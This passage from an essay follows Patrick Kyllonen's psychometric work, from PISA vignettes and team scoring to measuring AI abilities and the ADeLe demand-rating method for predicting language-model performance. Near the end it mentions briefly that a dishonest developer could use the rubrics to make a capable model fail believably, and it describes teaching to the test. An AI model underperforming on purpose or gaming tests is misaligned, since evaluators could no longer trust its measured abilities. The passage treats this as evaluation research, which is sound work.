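Even if students chose all their self-ratings at random, those who judged the vignettes severely would tend to score higher after recoding. They would do so on every question recoded with the same vignettes, so their answers would appear consistent. If severe judges were also better at mathematics, the recoded answers would correlate with mathematics as well. In the PISA data, He and colleagues found a correlation of .65 between a country's mathematics scores and how harshly its students judged the least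 supportive teacher in the vignettes.

The reversal that Kyllonen and Bertling found is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Recoding removes a distortion if students in high-scoring countries judge themselves as severely as they judge the vignettes, but it creates one if they are severe only about the vignettes. The correlation between countries could turn positive in either case. The improved comparability that He and colleagues found is more persuasive because it does not depend on mathematics scores, though using the same vignette ratings for several questions may have affected that result too. On this evidence, vignettes are useful for checking whether a difference between countries remains when the method changes, but recoded scores are not yet a sound basis for ranking countries.

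### Scoring one person in a team

Self-ratings are an especially doubtful way to measure teamwork. It is also hard to judge each person's skill by watching a team work, because the team produces one result and each member's behaviour depends on the others. For example, a good organiser may have little to do in a well-organised team, and a member may be quiet because their partner is talkative. *Innovative Assessment of Collaboration* (2017), which Kyllonen edited with Alina von Davier and Mengxiao Zhu, brought together specialists in workplace teams, tutoring, simulation, games and statistics to work on such problems.

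A single team's score is not enough to determine each member's contribution. If Ann and Ben together score 14, they could have contributed 7 each, or 12 and 2. If Ann and Cal then score 10, and Ben and Cal score 12, the contributions must be 6 for Ann, 8 for Ben and 4 for Cal. But this assumes that people contribute the same amount whoever they work with, which is doubtful in a test of collaboration. Checking that assumption requires more people, more combinations and more testing time.

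Recording everything each person says and does provides more data, but the usual statistical models don't fit it well. They assume that once a person's ability is known, one answer gives no further information about the next, whereas in a conversation each remark is a response to somebody else's.

Teachers often ask team members to rate one another instead. In a common method, each member divides a fixed number of points among the others, and a member's grade is the average number received. *Toward Valid and Reliable Assessment of Individual Contributions to Teamwork* argues that this method is valid but not reliable. The method can distort the result even when everyone is honest and perfectly informed. Suppose three people did 50%, 30% and 20% of the work, and each divides 100 points between the other two in proportion to what they did. The averages are about 67, 49 and 34, which correspond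 to shares of 45%, 32% and 23%. The person who did the most work loses credit to the other two because members can't give themselves points.

Test designers can avoid most of these difficulties by giving everyone the same computer-simulated partners, as PISA did in 2015. Scores are then much easier to compare, but they measure how well someone works with a scripted partner, which may differ from how well they work with other people.

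## From human ability tests to the evaluation of AI

PISA's teamwork test used software to help measure people. Kyllonen next considered whether tests made for people could help measure software, as part of *AI and the Future of Skills*, an OECD project that compares what AI and robots can do with the abilities that work requires. He wrote a chapter for the project's first volume, published in 2021.

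The volume's acknowledgements list Kyllonen as one of the project's "Critical Friends". Two others were Lucy Cheke, a psychologist at Cambridge, and José Hernández-Orallo, an AI researcher in Valencia and Cambridge. All three later co-authored the *Nature* paper. The OECD project may well have brought Kyllonen into that team, but this is an inference from the names and dates.

The OECD also credits Kyllonen as a developer of its AI Capability Indicators, which it released in June 2025. These rate AI on nine five-level scales, including language, problem solving and social interaction.

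### A reason for choosing tasks

Anyone testing AI has to choose from endless possible tasks. In *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence* (2021), Kyllonen argued that testers can justify their choice with a list of human abilities. The main models of human ability, including the CHC model, largely agree on eight to ten broad abilities. Researchers also know which tests measure each ability well. Good tests give reliable scores, load highly on the ability's factor and correlate highly with other tests of the same ability.

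Kyllonen then connected correlation with transfer. Two highly correlated tasks should share skills, so training on one should help with the other. If that also holds for machines, their results on a few well-chosen tests would help predict their performance on many tasks that nobody has tried.

There was also a practical argument for describing AI in terms of human abilities. The US Department of Labor already describes jobs this way in its O*NET database, where eight analysts rate the importance and level of 52 abilities for each of more than 950 occupations. Ratings of AI on similar abilities could be compared with those for jobs.

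Kyllonen did not think the CHC model was flawless. Critics had complained that it includes too many abilities on too little evidence, and that it puts recalling knowledge and producing ideas under one heading, although only the second is creative. Kyllonen judged that it might still be good enough for the purpose, and suggested these changes for AI:

| Human ability | Suggestion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
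| Fluid reasoning | Keep | Nearly or entirely the same as the general factor |
| Crystallised intelligence | Keep | Covers vocabulary, reading and general knowledge |
| Spatial ability | Keep | Covers imagining and transforming objects |
| Fluency and creativity | Keep | Covers producing many ideas or answers |
| Emotional intelligence | Add | Forms a separate factor in people |
| Collaboration and communication | Add | Likely to be valuable in future work |
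| Memory | Drop | Tests use arbitrary material, and working memory overlaps with reasoning |
| Processing speed | Drop | Tests are mostly easy versions of other tests |
| Hearing, touch, smell and movement | Treat as less central | Outside the project's focus on cognitive abilities |

One test of emotional intelligence describes Hasad, who is good with appliances but cannot get a new phone to work. Test takers choose whether he is most likely to feel distressed, confused, surprised, relieved or frustrated. For collaboration, Kyllonen suggested tasks in which each team member has different information and the team can choose well only by sharing it. He was unsure whether anyone could set up such a test for a machine.

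Kyllonen's case for dropping memory is weaker than it looks. It rests partly on the close relation between working memory and reasoning in people, which goes back to the 1990 paper. This relation makes a memory test partly redundant for people, but a computer can store a long list perfectly and reason badly. Kyllonen's other argument, that technology reduces the need to memorise arbitrary material, is more convincing because it doesn't depend on correlations between human abilities.

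Leaving out movement is also odd in a chapter covering robotics, especially since Kyllonen noted that movement matters in many jobs. The OECD's later indicators do include scales for manipulation and robotic intelligence.

The AI researcher François Chollet had drawn a different lesson from psychometrics. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that tests of flexibility and generality should leave out crystallised abilities and concentrate on how well a system acquires new skills. The disagreement is mostly about the purpose of testing. A system's existing knowledge matters a great deal to an employer, even though it may reveal little about how well the system learns.

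### Old problems with tests, in machines

Kyllonen thought three concepts from human testing would be useful whatever list of abilities researchers chose. One was construct-irrelevant variance. For example, an AI system capable of doing the mathematics in a question could still fail it because it misread the diagram.

Another was teaching to the test, which raises scores without raising the ability behind them. Chollet describes an extreme form in which developers look at the tasks in a human intelligence test, work out the general solution themselves and write it into a program. ANALOGY, a program from the 1960s, was an early example. Kyllonen suggested looking for systems whose performance on one test is out of line with their performance on related tests. But to apply that check to machines, researchers must first know on which tests their scores should correlate.

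The third was construct underrepresentation, in which a test covers only part of the ability. A vocabulary test is a useful indicator of people's verbal ability because those who know many words also tend to understand paragraphs. An electronic dictionary contains far more words than any person knows but cannot understand a paragraph. A narrow test that works fairly well for people can therefore be useless for machines.

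### Do human correlations apply to machines?

The main weakness in the 2021 argument is that the correlations come from people, who have similar brains and many similar experiences. Language models don't share that background. Zhou and colleagues point out in the preprint that models may solve extremely hard college-level mathematics problems and still struggle with some basic arithmetic.

Some evidence suggests that language models' benchmark scores share common factors. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues discuss two studies that applied factor analysis to these scores. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić and colleagues found a single general factor. Neither result matches the eight to ten broad abilities found in people.

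The correlations could also come from differences in the amount of computing used to train the models. Suppose two tests each correlate at .9 with that amount and have nothing else in common. Across all models they will correlate at .81 (.9 × .9), but among models trained with the same amount of computing they won't correlate at all. Improving a model's score on one test would then not improve its score on the other.

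Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) raise this possibility in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, a position paper that first appeared in 2025. Their main objection is broader: test developers choose and score items using the answers of a particular group of people, so a score has its intended meaning only for people similar to that group. Sühr and colleagues compare giving such a test to a language model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

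They set out the problem with a standard model of how a person's answer to an item depends on a trait:

answer = α + λ × trait + error

Here α is the item's baseline and λ is its loading on the trait. A test is "measurement invariant" if people or systems with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. If λ differs between people and language models, the same score can correspond to different levels of the trait in the two groups.

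Sühr and colleagues illustrated this by giving GPT-4 a personality questionnaire 100 times. One item is about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was .60, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variance in answers. For GPT-4, the loading was .25, so open-mindedness explained only about 6%.

The experiment is good evidence against reading GPT-4's answers as a human personality profile, but much weaker evidence about ability tests. The answers all came from one model, so the differences between them reflect random variation in its output, whereas the human data reflect differences between people. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable. But their general argument doesn't depend on the experiment, because anyone who claims a test measures the same ability in people and machines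 needs evidence for it.

Even so, Sühr and colleagues, like Kyllonen, draw on the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the guidelines that American test developers follow, and they suggest these guidelines as a model for AI evaluation. *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* (2025) recommends another method from psychometrics, which is to estimate the characteristics of each benchmark question and then choose questions to suit the model being tested. Researchers can use this method without giving a model any human test.

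### How ADeLe works

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) starts by rating what each task requires, much as O*NET's analysts rate jobs. It does not rely on human test scores or on correlations between tests.

The team wrote 18 rubrics for rating a task's demands from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high). Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. For example, in a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. According to Zhou and colleagues, working out where Sally will look for the marble may require level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

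The last two rubrics cover how unusual a task is and how much material it contains. A model may solve a familiar task from memory, which makes it seem more able than it is. A larger volume of material makes it seem less able. A model that gets 95% of simple additions right will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, although ten additions require no more mathematical ability than one. A separate scale records how hard the answer is to guess.

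GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated 16,108 items on all 18 rubrics, for a total of 289,944 ratings. To check these, five of the co-authors rated a sample of 50 items for each rubric. Three people rated each item and discussed any large disagreements. Agreement between their final ratings and GPT-4o's averaged .86 on an index where anything above .70 generally counts as good.

The researchers then give the items to an AI model. To measure its logical reasoning at level 3, they select items that require level 3 in logical reasoning and no more than level 3 in anything else. This reduces the chance that the model fails because of a higher demand on another ability. They calculate the share of these items the model gets right, do the same at the other levels, and fit a falling curve to the results. The model's ability is roughly the level at which the curve passes 50%, so a model with an ability of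 4 succeeds on about half of level 4 tasks.

The resulting ability profile can be compared with the demands of a new task. Zhou and colleagues give an example with four abilities:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Task's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |

The model is predicted to fail because its second ability is two levels too low. Comparing totals would wrongly suggest success, since the abilities add up to 9 and the demands only to 5. In Thurstone's weighted sum, a strong ability can make up for a weak one, but here the model's surplus in the third ability doesn't help. Raising the second ability from 2 to 4 would make success on that demand about as likely as failure, and reliable success would require a still higher level.

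The team made its predictions with a statistical program called an assessor, which learns from a model's past successes and failures how the demand ratings relate to the model's chance of success. This usually works better than comparing the two profiles directly, because the assessor can learn how different demands combine.

### What the study found

The preprint covers 15 language models: six from OpenAI, five from Meta's LLaMA family and four smaller DeepSeek models that were trained on output from the larger DeepSeek-R1. The items came from 63 tasks in 20 existing benchmarks, including law school admission questions, chemistry problems and olympiad mathematics.

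Many of the benchmarks did not measure what their designers intended. Some required abilities other than the intended one, a problem close to what Kyllonen had called construct-irrelevant variance. Others lacked items at some levels of difficulty, so they could not distinguish models across the whole range of ability.

The profiles also showed that larger models mainly had more knowledge, while models trained to reason at length before answering did better at quantitative and logical reasoning, learning and abstraction, and, to the researchers' surprise, understanding other minds. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) connects the *Nature* version's results to the dispute over whether AI can reason. Studies that reached opposite conclusions had often tested reasoning at very different levels of difficulty.

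To test the predictions, Zhou and colleagues compared their assessor with two others that worked from the text of each question. One used numerical representations of the words, and the other was a language model they had trained to predict success. The assessor based on demand ratings predicted better, especially for tasks and benchmarks not in its training data. Once the ratings existed, it took about four seconds per model on a laptop processor, whereas training the language model took around 300 hours on a graphics processor.

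The advantage on new tasks is the most important result, because an assessor that had only learned the quirks of particular benchmarks should do badly there. It is also the best available answer to the doubt about whether tasks correlate in machines as they do in people. ADeLe can work even if the correlations differ, as long as a model that succeeds on some tasks also succeeds on others with similar demands. The predictions suggest that this is true often enough to be useful.

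However, the items were unusually easy to mark, because the team left out tasks with long answers or several valid ones and removed questions on which two AI graders disagreed. Creative work and collaboration, two of the abilities Kyllonen wanted to include in 2021, rarely produce answers that are so easy to mark. Good predictions on these items therefore don't guarantee good predictions for most office work.

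The models are also old. The newest OpenAI model in the preprint was the December 2024 version of o1, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The scales have no upper limit, so the method can in principle measure these newer models. But the first version of the rubrics groups all levels from 5 upwards together, and the team completed each curve by assuming that success falls to zero by level 20. An ability score above 5 therefore depends partly on that assumption, and measuring today's best models properly would require harder items and finer rubrics.

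### How far ADeLe answers the critics

ADeLe meets one of the main demands of Sühr and colleagues. They wanted measures that stay valid without a fixed population of models, because models change so quickly. Factor analysis has to compare many models, but ADeLe can profile a single model, and adding or removing others doesn't change its profile.

The scales still refer to human performance. The team intended each level to be about ten times harder than the one below, so that roughly one person in 100 could solve a level 3 task and one in 1,000 a level 4 task. They based this on education statistics and extended it to the other abilities as a rule of thumb. The levels are therefore not measured success rates, and a model that scores 4 does not necessarily match the best person in 1,000.

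Accurate predictions also do not prove that a model has the ability named in the rubric. If tasks that people rate as requiring a lot of "understanding other minds" are also hard for language models, the ratings will help predict failure, whatever its cause. Sühr and colleagues would want more evidence before calling this the same trait in people and machines. The prediction may still be enough for someone deciding whether to trust a model with a task.

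Other frameworks from 2025 and 2026 also start from human abilities. One of them, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses the CHC model.

### Kyllonen's role and views

ADeLe applies several ideas that Kyllonen had worked with for decades, but Kyllonen should not be credited with its design. Zhou and colleagues adapted its abilities from a list that Songül Tolan, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had used to study the effects of AI on jobs. That list drew on research into animals and AI as well as people. Kyllonen was not among the five co-authors who checked GPT-4o's ratings. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* attributes the wider project to researchers at Cambridge, Microsoft and Princeton, and does not list ETS among the founding institutions.

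The preprint does agree with Kyllonen's chapter on some choices. It describes working memory and processing speed as "not very insightful" for AI, and it leaves out auditory processing because the tested models worked with text.

Kyllonen's published views on AI are about how to measure it. The 2021 chapter does not discuss the risks of AI, when it might reach human-level ability or how governments should regulate it. The ADeLe preprint, which presents the joint views of a large team, touches on safety and regulation, mainly as reasons to measure abilities accurately. It warns that overestimating a system could lead people to use it before it is ready, and that a dishonest developer could use the rubrics to make a capable model fail in a believable way.

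In the post *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of Kyllonen's co-authors suggests, as a personal opinion, that similar scales could measure how AI systems tend to behave as well as what they can do, which might help researchers check whether the systems are safe.
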